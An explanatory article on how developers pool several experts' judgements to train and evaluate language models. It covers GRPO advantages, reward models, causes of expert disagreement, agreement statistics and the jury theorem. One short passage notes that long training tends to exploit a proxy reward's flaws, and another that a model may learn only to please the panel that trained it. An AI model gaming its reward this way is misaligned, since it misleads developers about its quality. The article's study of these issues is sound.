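# Pooling the judgements of several experts to train and evaluate language models

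## Why several experts are asked, and what reinforcement learning needs from them

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to judge the quality of a model's answers both while training the model and when deciding whether it is fit for use. A computer can judge some kinds of work, but developers need experts to judge medical advice, legal analysis or a research plan, and experts often disagree. Pooling means combining several experts' judgements of the same kind of work into one signal. These experts form an expert panel, and the rule for combining their judgements, such as a majority vote or a mean, is called a pooling rule.

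In an invented example, a patient on a blood thinner writes that she has had a headache for three days and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A advises against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol, and lists the warning signs that mean she should go to hospital. Answer B also advises against ibuprofen, but tells her to see a doctor today because a lasting headache in someone on a blood thinner can mean bleeding in the head. Of five physicians who compare the answers, three prefer A because it is clear and does not send every patient with a headache to the emergency department. The other two prefer B because they think a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary visit.

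If the developer had asked only one of the five, picked at random, there would have been a 60% chance of recording A as the better answer and a 40% chance of recording B, and the record would not show that the experts were closely divided. Splits like this are common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large set of model answers to health questions. For *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on a medical model that works with sound, six physicians judged the same 18 pairs of answers and were unanimous on four.

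Developers have nonetheless often relied on one opinion. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early landmark in training on human preferences, about 40 contractors compared answers, but most comparisons were judged by only one person to limit costs. The contractors were ordinary annotators who had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

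### How a reward changes a model

A three-to-two vote must be turned into a number before a training run can use it. Reinforcement learning is a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt, in this case the patient's message, and writes an answer. It draws each fragment of text at random from a set of probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Each complete answer, or complete sequence of actions if the model works with tools, is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives the rollout a number, called the reward. In the next step, the update, the training program slightly adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward rollouts less so. The loop then repeats with the changed policy and may run for thousands of rounds. Most training recipes also include a penalty that keeps the policy close to the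 model it started from, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

No one in this loop gives the policy an example answer to copy, so the physicians' knowledge can reach it only through the reward.

A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since on an easy question it may be poor and on a hard one excellent. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by having the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

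advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the patient with the headache, and each of the five physicians marks each answer as acceptable or not. The developer can pool the marks for each answer by taking their mean, or by majority vote, which gives 1 to an answer that most of the panel accepts and 0 to any other.

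| Answer | Physicians who accept it | Reward, mean | Advantage | Reward, majority | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +1.63 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.82 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.82 | 0 | −1 |

The physicians' opinions are the same in both halves of the table, but the training differs. Under the mean, the second answer's score equals the group's average, so the update pushes it neither up nor down. Under the majority vote, the update pushes it up as strongly as the answer that all five accepted. The choice of pooling rule therefore affects what the policy learns.

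GRPO makes some of the panel's errors harmless and others worse. If one physician is stricter than the rest but marks all four answers, she lowers every reward in the group by about the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the effect. If she marks only two of the four and a lenient colleague marks the others, their difference in strictness becomes a difference between the answers' rewards, and the policy trains on it. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify one physician's indecision. If three answers have three acceptances each and the fourth has four, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had five acceptances and the others had none. When every answer in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no direction for improvement. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation. Majority votes produce such ties more easily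 than means do, because they treat three acceptances the same as five.

### From votes to a reward model

In practice physicians seldom mark every answer, and often they only compare answers instead. Choosing the better of two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that for some tasks people also find comparing easier than scoring. The developer then uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good a new answer is. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

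The link between numbers and votes is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and so removes any such constant.

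The reward model is fitted by choosing the parameters that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the developer enters the five physicians' votes one by one, the gap that best fits this pair is the one whose sigmoid equals 3/5, which is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Many developers instead record only the majority's choice, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as the standard practice where several annotators label the same pair. The record then shows that A is better but not that the vote was close. For this pair alone, a larger gap now always fits better, so only the other comparisons in the data and the limits of the training procedure keep the gap from growing.

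Under either treatment, the formula includes the two answers but not the person who voted. The standard reward model assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that every annotator's choices come from the same underlying preferences. A gap of 0.41 describes an imaginary physician who, asked repeatedly about the headache, would choose A six times in ten. The real panel may instead consist of three people who would always choose A and two who would always choose B. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with annotators who use a scoring scale differently, likewise objects that a reward model trained on pooled data fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, found that most methods treat feedback from many people as though one person had given it. This may do little damage when a question has a right answer and a few raters are careless, but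 it is harder to defend for the headache, where the two sides differ over how much a missed bleed should count.

### Tasks a computer can check, and tasks it cannot

None of this is necessary when a program can check the model's output, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and distinguishes it from training on human preferences, where the goal is hard to write down and the data are noisier.

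Automatic checks allow training on more answers than any panel of experts could read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a model that learned mathematics, coding and logic this way. At each of 10,400 training steps, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers scored without an expert reading them. For general requests that could not be checked automatically, the company used reward models.

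Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call tasks without a test "fuzzy", and give alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. They focus on tasks that a human expert could still judge well, given enough time. Advising the patient with the headache is one such task. A program could check that the answer mentions ibuprofen and that a dose is within the permitted range, but it couldn't settle the panel's disagreement about urgency.

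Expert time is the limiting resource. Suppose a modest training run produces 100,000 rollouts, roughly the number Ye and Benton needed for strong gains on their two tasks, and a careful reading of each takes ten minutes. One expert per rollout would then require about 16,700 hours in total. Three would require 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time expert work at 1,800 hours a year. Five physicians per rollout, as in the headache case, would require more than 83,000 hours. Reading each of the 5.3 million answers in *DeepSeek-R1* once, at the same pace, would take almost 900,000 hours.

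The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the total time is proportional to it. The physicians in *MedSonor* each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds per comparison. At that pace, 100,000 judgements take 1,250 hours, or 3,750 hours if three experts judge each item. A large company could pay for that. But 45 seconds is not long enough to read a legal memorandum or work through a research plan, and expert judgement is scarcest for tasks like these. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a large effort, collected 26,804 comparisons of model answers and some 376,000 ratings on separate criteria from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. Those comparisons would cover about a quarter of the modest run, with only one expert judging each item.

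A larger budget would not remove the delay either, because the policy cannot take its next step until it has the rewards for the current one. With 512 answers per step at ten minutes each, fifty experts working in parallel would need about an hour and three quarters for every update, and training takes thousands of updates. Collecting all the judgements beforehand does not help much, because the policy changes as it trains and soon writes answers unlike any the panel has seen.

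In high-compute reinforcement learning, the policy produces far more rollouts than experts can judge. Christiano and colleagues met this problem in 2017 with video games and simulated robots, and called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". Their remedy, which is still the usual one, was to have people judge a small sample and build an automated scorer that imitates their judgement to score the rest. Such a scorer is called a proxy reward. It may be a reward model or a grader, which is a language model instructed to score answers. Because a proxy is always imperfect, long training tends to exploit its flaws, a problem known as over-optimisation.

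### Four places to pool

When a proxy such as a reward model stands between the panel and the policy, a developer can combine opinions at more than one stage. The earliest stage is labelling the answers. For example, five physicians vote on answers A and B, the pooling rule turns their votes into one label or one average, and the reward model trains on the result. The pooled judgements can also come from a language model. To build its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI had one language model judge each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and averaged the four verdicts. This reduces the effect of answer order but doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time.

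Experts can also pool their views before anyone scores an answer, by writing a rubric together. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, that a grader can apply to any number of answers. For the headache, all five physicians would probably accept "advises against ibuprofen", but they would have to argue about how many points "tells the patient to see a doctor today" deserves. The same disagreement split the vote, but here the physicians can discuss it before grading starts. The points they agree on would then apply to every later rollout on that prompt.

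The third place to pool judgements is among the proxies, where a developer can train several reward models, or run several graders, and combine their scores for each rollout. Christiano and colleagues averaged an ensemble of reward predictors. In one of their methods, Ye and Benton combined the three grading prompts that best matched their expert's scores, though the expert in that study was a stronger language model standing in for a human specialist. This kind of pooling takes no extra expert time per rollout, which makes it attractive in a long training run. But the proxies often learn from the same few judgements, so when those are wrong, the proxies are likely to make the same errors.

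The last stage is to evaluate the trained model. A few hundred answers may be enough for this, so several experts can read each one. *MedSonor* pooled its physicians' votes at this stage, averaging them within each comparison before ranking the models, so that a pair with six readers did not count for more than a pair with one. But if the five physicians whose votes trained the model also grade it, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to please those five. A held-out panel, whose members supplied none of the training signal, guards against this. OpenAI hired a held-out group of annotators in 2022 for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

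## Why experts disagree, and how disagreement is measured

The three-to-two vote on the headache does not show why the physicians split. If one of them misread an answer, asking her again might change the vote to four to one, but the vote would stay the same if they differ over how much a missed bleed should count.

Developers used to treat most such splits as mistakes that a majority vote would remove. In 2024, *Diverging Preferences* challenged that assumption using two sets of comparisons by ordinary annotators. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which people had only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, and a pair could fall into several. Answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref splits and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones,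 while errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24%.

Those annotators mostly judged everyday requests. When specialists judge specialist work, it helps to separate five sources of disagreement, because each needs a different remedy.

### Five sources of disagreement

Experts make careless mistakes, and they are inconsistent even when they are careful. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Agreement on atypia among different pathologists was barely lower, at 48%, in other research the paper cites. Much of the apparent disagreement among pathologists may therefore come from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

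Some experts are consistently more lenient or harsher than their colleagues. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, to score descriptions of fictional AI systems for compliance with the European Union's AI Act. On a five-point scale, one scored about 0.9 points too low and another 0.6 points too high. When those two were excluded, the panel's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), rose from 0.651 to 0.786.

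Experts may also disagree because a case leaves out information they need. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a server and described its strengths. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. The prompt did not specify which the user wanted, so the annotators had to guess.

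Experts also differ in knowledge and skill. *The logic of medical reasoning*, an article on clinical diagnosis, quotes an estimate that differences in skill can explain 44% of the variation in diagnoses of pneumonia. When experts differ in skill, a majority vote can do harm by overruling the most skilled reader.

Finally, experts who know the same facts may hold different values or accept different risks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions to rate 360 model answers to mental health questions. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, even though the safety rules are clearer there than elsewhere. According to the paper, the likely reasons are different tolerance of clinical risk and different views on how firmly a model should direct the user. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account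 of good care that explained their ratings. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, though three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement by whether it comes from the person, the person's response to a particular case, or the moment. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives an example of each. Some judges hand down harsher sentences on average than others (level noise), insurance underwriters price the same policy differently (pattern noise), and a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (occasion noise). Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance, and that the rest is noise.

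The five sources fit this scheme, though not one to one.

| Source | How it could arise over the headache | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inconsistency | A physician overlooks the word "today" in answer B | Occasion |
| Leniency or severity | A physician gives every answer a low mark | Level |
| Missing information | The patient does not say whether she has had a fall, and physicians assume different things | Pattern if the assumption is a habit, occasion if it is a guess |
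| Different knowledge | One physician knows more about how often blood thinners cause bleeding in the head | Pattern |
| Different values | One physician would send many patients to hospital to catch one bleed | Pattern, or level if she is cautious about everything |

Level noise affects marks but cancels out in a choice between A and B. Averaging a physician's repeated judgements of the same case reduces occasion noise but not pattern noise, because that part of her judgement stays the same each time. The label "noise" fits some sources of disagreement better than others. A slip is unwanted, but the psychiatrists' differences reflect a real question about care, which averaging hides.

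### From raw agreement to kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two physicians who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

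Chance agreement is the rate at which two experts would agree if each kept their own overall share of yes and no answers but assigned the answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) paired 1,015 passages from French court decisions with articles of the Civil Code. Two of the authors, both trained in French civil law, independently decided for each pair whether the court had applied the article without naming it.

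| | Annotator 2: yes | Annotator 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| Annotator 1: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

The two annotators agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 passages, or 66.6%. Annotator 1 said yes to 50.0% of the passages and Annotator 2 to 67.1%. By chance alone, both would say yes to 0.500 × 0.671 = 33.6% of them and both would say no to 0.500 × 0.329 = 16.4%, so chance agreement is 50.0%. Kappa is then (0.666 − 0.500) ÷ (1 − 0.500) = 0.33, which means that agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

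The same two people also read 100 pairs that a language model had already rejected as unlikely. Annotator 1 said no to all 100 and Annotator 2 said no to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time. Two people saying no at those rates would agree by chance on 1.00 × 0.98 = 98% of pairs, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.98) ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 0. Kappa is zero because the pairs included too few plausible examples of a yes to distinguish careful reading from a habit of saying no, not because the annotators had become worse at the task.

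Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it appears whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists judged each of 908 criticisms.

| Question about the criticism | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
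|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come with enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Kappa ranks the three questions in the opposite order from raw agreement. Kim and colleagues therefore preferred Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement falls as one verdict becomes dominant, while kappa's rises. But two people who ticked "correct" every time without reading would also score highly on AC1. Another alternative, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, depends only on observed agreement. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports all three statistics, which is more informative than reporting any one of them. A reader who knows the raw agreement and how common each verdict was can work out most of the rest.

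Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to larger panels by counting pairs of experts. In the earlier headache example, all five physicians accepted the first answer, so all ten possible pairs agreed. The physicians split three to two on each of the other three answers, so only four of the ten pairs agreed on each. Average agreement is therefore 55%. Of the 20 verdicts, 12 were acceptances, or 60%, which makes chance agreement 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Fleiss' kappa is (0.55 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.06. The paradox affects this statistic too. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers gave the same verdict on 74% of answers when asked whether an answer was free of invented facts, yet Fleiss' kappa was negative. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, so the exact value means little.

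### When experts give scores

On a ten-point scale, a 7 and an 8 are closer to agreement than a 2 and a 9. Weighted versions of kappa take this into account by counting large gaps more heavily. Another common choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between experts + leftover variance)

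Psychiatrists' ratings of mental health answers had ICCs between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on which quality they were rating. At least 70% of the variation in their scores therefore came from something other than differences between the answers.

Published ICCs are hard to compare because there are several versions. The consistency version excludes the variance between experts, so it measures whether they rank answers alike and ignores how lenient each one is. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers from eight institutions scored three AI systems. The consistency ICC for the panel's average score was 0.888, but absolute agreement, which also takes leniency into account, was only low to moderate. The reviewers largely agreed on which systems were better but used the scale differently. Group relative policy optimisation needs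 only consistency if the same experts score every answer in a group; otherwise, it needs absolute agreement.

Other versions of the ICC describe the average of a whole panel instead of a single expert, and these are always higher when experts agree at all. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts scored simulated counselling sessions. On four of the five scales, the ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 for one expert and between 0.79 and 0.84 for an average. The higher figures are probably too high, because only eight to ten experts rated each session and the usual formula for averaging nine of them gives 0.69 to 0.76. The paper treats the averages as descriptive. The version in *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a paper on choosing news articles, also assumes that the experts are a random sample of possible judges, but the paper's panel was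 hand-picked, as most expert panels are.

### Peer review and law

Scientists judging one another's work disagree about as much as physicians do. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. Because most submissions are rejected, two committees can agree often without agreeing on what to accept. Kim and colleagues report that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, 50.6% in 2021 and 49.5% in a similar experiment in 2014. If the 2021 committees accepted equal shares of the papers, these figures imply an acceptance rate of about 23% and a kappa of about 0.35.

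Reviewers of grant proposals also agree only modestly, across disciplines and countries. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes this less to incompetence than to reviewers emphasising different aspects of quality, which is pattern noise. It also argues that low agreement limits how closely any other method, including a language model, can match the reviewers. However, a model can agree with reviewers more closely than they agree with one another. Suppose each proposal has one true quality, reviewers' errors are independent, and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.36. A model that measured true quality perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.6 with each reviewer, the square root of 0.36. This calculation does not apply if reviewers value different things, because there is then no single true quality to measure.

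How much legal experts agree depends on the task. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts with Swiss master's degrees graded the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.49. The scores differed by 1.95 points on average, which could decide whether a student passes.

The 66.6% agreement in the French study comes from deliberately difficult material, because a language model had first selected passages it classified as genuine applications of an article. A third legal expert settled the 339 disputed passages and sided with the stricter annotator in 73.5% of them. In 43.4% of the disputes, the expert found only facts or a party's claims, with no judicial reasoning. The two annotators consistently drew the line between fact and law in different places, so one accepted far more passages as genuine applications than the other.

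Floro and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the false positives from their best automatic classifier fell on disputed passages. The classifier was more prone to false positives on these passages, but much of the two-thirds reflects how many of them there were. About 93% of the disputes were resolved as a no, so disputed passages made up roughly 56% of all the passages on which a false positive was possible.

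### Where physicians' disagreement comes from in HealthBench

Agreement statistics measure how much experts disagree but do not show the causes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, by Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas, tries to find them by dividing up the variance in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a model's answer met one written criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. That corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, close to the values for the NeurIPS committees and the French annotators.

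Borgohain and Mariathas coded yes as 1 and no as 0, and modelled each vote as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the physician, an effect of the criterion, and a residual.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Leftover | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component is small, so level noise hardly matters in HealthBench. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average says yes only about 7 percentage points more often. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. In *AIReg-Bench*, by contrast, two of the six annotators caused much of the disagreement. Reliability weights that corrected only for leniency would therefore have helped that panel, but would have almost nothing to correct in HealthBench.

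Some criteria are easier to meet than others, which accounts for the 15.8%. But the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the method. Physicians disagree about easy and hard criteria at fairly similar rates.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the leftover 81.8% of the variance as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it must also contain real differences between answers. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another does not, the statistical model has no term for that difference, so it ends up in the leftover. The two parts can be roughly separated using the rate of disagreement. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no votes the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. This is about 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from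 leniency leaves nearly 60% for pattern and occasion noise together, which would still be the largest component. Real differences between answers would account for a little over 20% of the total.

The researchers looked for features that might explain the disagreement and mostly found none. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference. Physicians did not disagree less when judging cases in their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases assigned to them. A program that used a numerical summary of each case's full text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

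Missing information was the clearest exception. In a separate process, physicians had labelled prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, covering 8,526 cases. Where the prompt left out context or was ambiguous, physicians split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01). This may be because physicians often agree about what is unknown in medicine, and can agree that a good answer should admit it.

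For the headache, this suggests that the panel might have disagreed less if the patient had said how severe the pain was and whether she had hit her head. The evidence is indirect, because nobody added the missing facts and asked the physicians again. The effect is also limited, since the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The labels describe the whole prompt, but physicians may disagree about one answer to it and agree about another.

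Physicians also disagreed most about middling answers and least about clearly good ones. They split on 38.5% of cases in the lowest-quality group, where fewer than half of the votes were yes, and on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% were yes. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the relationship as an inverted U, with little disagreement at either extreme. Part of this pattern arises because they used the same votes to measure quality and disagreement, and votes that are nearly all yes leave little room for a split. When they excluded each case from the estimate of its own quality, the share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

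The small number of physicians per case is another limit. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two, so nearly every split was one against one. Such a tie cannot show whether one physician held an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Using the pathologists' 53% as a guide, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover, but they have no direct measurement. Showing physicians some of the same cases again weeks later would provide one.

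## When a pooled judgement is better than a single one

A panel does better than one expert when its members make different mistakes, because the others can outvote whoever misjudges a particular answer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about when this works.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a theorem about a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes that the members are independent, so learning that one of them was right doesn't change the chance that the others were. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and approaches certainty in a very large group.

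Suppose five physicians independently judge whether an answer contains a dangerous error, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are.

| Physicians who are right | Ways this can happen | Probability of each way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.7³ × 0.3² | 30.9% |

The total is 83.7%, nearly 14 points better than one physician. Three physicians would reach 78.4% and nine would reach 90.1%, so each extra pair adds less than the one before. The theorem also implies that pooling lowers accuracy when each physician is wrong more often than right. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right only 31.7% of the time.

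All of this applies only when one option is correct regardless of how people vote. Whether ibuprofen is risky for someone on a blood thinner has a correct answer in this sense. There may be none for how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth catching one bleed, so a larger panel would only give a more exact count of opinions.

Diagnosis is a good test of pooling because researchers can often establish what was wrong with the patient. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' separate readings of mammograms. The pooled decisions caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' independent diagnoses of online cases. Groups of two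 were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field.

Pooling can also make up for a lack of expertise. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, non-experts on a training website identified 58.6% of lesions correctly alone. Groups of four reached 64.9% and groups of eight reached 68.5%, about the same as a single expert's 68.4%.

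### What shared errors cost

Real experts are rarely independent. To see what that costs, treat each expert's score as the true quality of the answer plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ (rho). When n experts' errors are added together, the variance of the sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the mean divides this by n²:

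variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With independent experts, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose mean would be as precise as the real panel's:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation ρ is 0.3, five experts are equivalent to 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.3, independent ones. As the number of experts grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent experts.

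| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | No limit on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number can have a low ceiling however many sources are added. When physicians' errors correlate at 0.3, expanding a panel from five to ten doubles the cost but adds the equivalent of only 0.4 of an independent physician. Replacing the original five with five whose errors correlate at 0.1 adds the equivalent of 1.3.

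The effective number describes the precision of a mean, but two panels with the same effective number can differ in how often their majority vote is right. Two invented panels illustrate this. In the first, one item in five contains a trap, and each expert is right on 30% of those items and 80% of the others. In the second, the experts judge independently on 81% of items and all copy one colleague on the rest. In both panels, each expert is right 70% of the time overall and the correlation between experts is about 0.19, so five experts have an effective number of 2.8.

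A majority of five is right 78.6% of the time in the first panel and 81.1% in the second. With very large panels, these figures rise to 80% and 94%. Adding experts to the first panel doesn't help with the traps, because most experts fall for each one. The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem that has the same consequence. In that version, the probability that a huge group is right equals the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

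### Why experts err together

A secret ballot stops experts from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The encyclopedia describes causes that affect many voters at once, such as shared evidence, concepts, methods and working conditions. Physicians who trained at similar hospitals may have learned the same outdated rule. If they all consult one guideline, a mistake in it will affect all their judgements. The answer they are judging can also mislead them, for instance if it confidently cites a plausible guideline that does not exist.

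Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between two judges using five factors. Some describe the judges, such as how reliable they are and how they weigh each piece of information, and others describe the case. The most important factor was how strongly the pieces of information in the case correlate with one another. When they all support the same conclusion, experts who weigh them differently still agree, so a panel with varied backgrounds may be less independent than it looks.

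Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in panels of language models, where running another judge costs little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to questions with trusted labels. Their main panel of ten judges combined five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes when judging how one sentence relates to another.

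Even so, the three leading models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more often than the average member. A mixed panel of six leading and five weaker models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time. Adding independent judges raised the effective number but also brought in less accurate judges. Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number to predict a majority's accuracy.

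Voting did worse than the best single model on a test of legal knowledge in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. On average, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These shared errors are the paper's explanation for the result, but differences in skill probably contributed too, since weaker models' votes count as much as the best model's. The comparison also favours the single model, because a developer without an answer key would not know which model was best.

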